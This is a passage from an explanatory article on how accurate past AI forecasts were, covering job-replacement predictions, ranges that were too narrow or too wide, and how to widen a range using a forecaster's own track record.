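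Famous forecasts that AI would replace whole jobs have a worse record. Radiologists kept their jobs, driverless taxis came years late, and the AI Forecast Ledger counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. A job includes many tasks, and employers can't replace a worker until AI handles nearly all of them reliably. But these examples are famous because they failed. The forecasters in Todd's review mostly predicted, correctly, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

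Forecast errors may depend as much on the kind of task as on whether it is a test. According to Planned Obsolescence, experts in 2016 expected too much progress in robotics and games and too little in language and programming. They thought AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 but would not prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066.

### Ranges that are too narrow

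Forecasters who give a range as well as a best guess can guess too high or too low and still judge their uncertainty correctly. An 80% range should contain the result four times out of five. In the contests and surveys, when forecasts were too low, the results often fell far outside the forecasters' ranges. The superforecasters of 2021 thought the actual MMLU and MATH scores extremely unlikely, and the experts of 2022 gave less than a 10% chance to eight of the nine milestones that came early.

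Optimists also gave ranges that were too narrow. Prieto found that when Metaculus forecasts were too high, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more than half the time. If the ranges had been the right width, only one in five of these forecasts should have missed by that much. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. He had postponed the date from 1978, but the new range was still too narrow.

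Not all forecasts were overconfident. In the 2016 survey, nearly all outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. Steinhardt, who in 2021 had underestimated progress on MATH even more than the superforecasters did, made new predictions in 2022, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. Feedback on his earlier errors probably helped him, but people who predict human-level AI decades ahead never get such feedback.

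A forecast's range can be too wide to be useful. In 1977 John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, said it would take between five and 500 years. His forecast was hard to prove wrong, but nobody could have planned around it.

A forecaster's own record gives a better idea of how wide a range should be. If someone's 80% ranges have contained only half of the results, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 1.9 times as wide. For a forecast test score of 40%, a range of 30% to 50% becomes 21% to 59%. For a quantity that grows by multiples, such as revenue, the correction applies to the multiple, so a range from half to twice the central forecast becomes roughly a quarter to nearly four times. Even these wider ranges may be too narrow when a new training method arrives, because it can push many results in the same direction.
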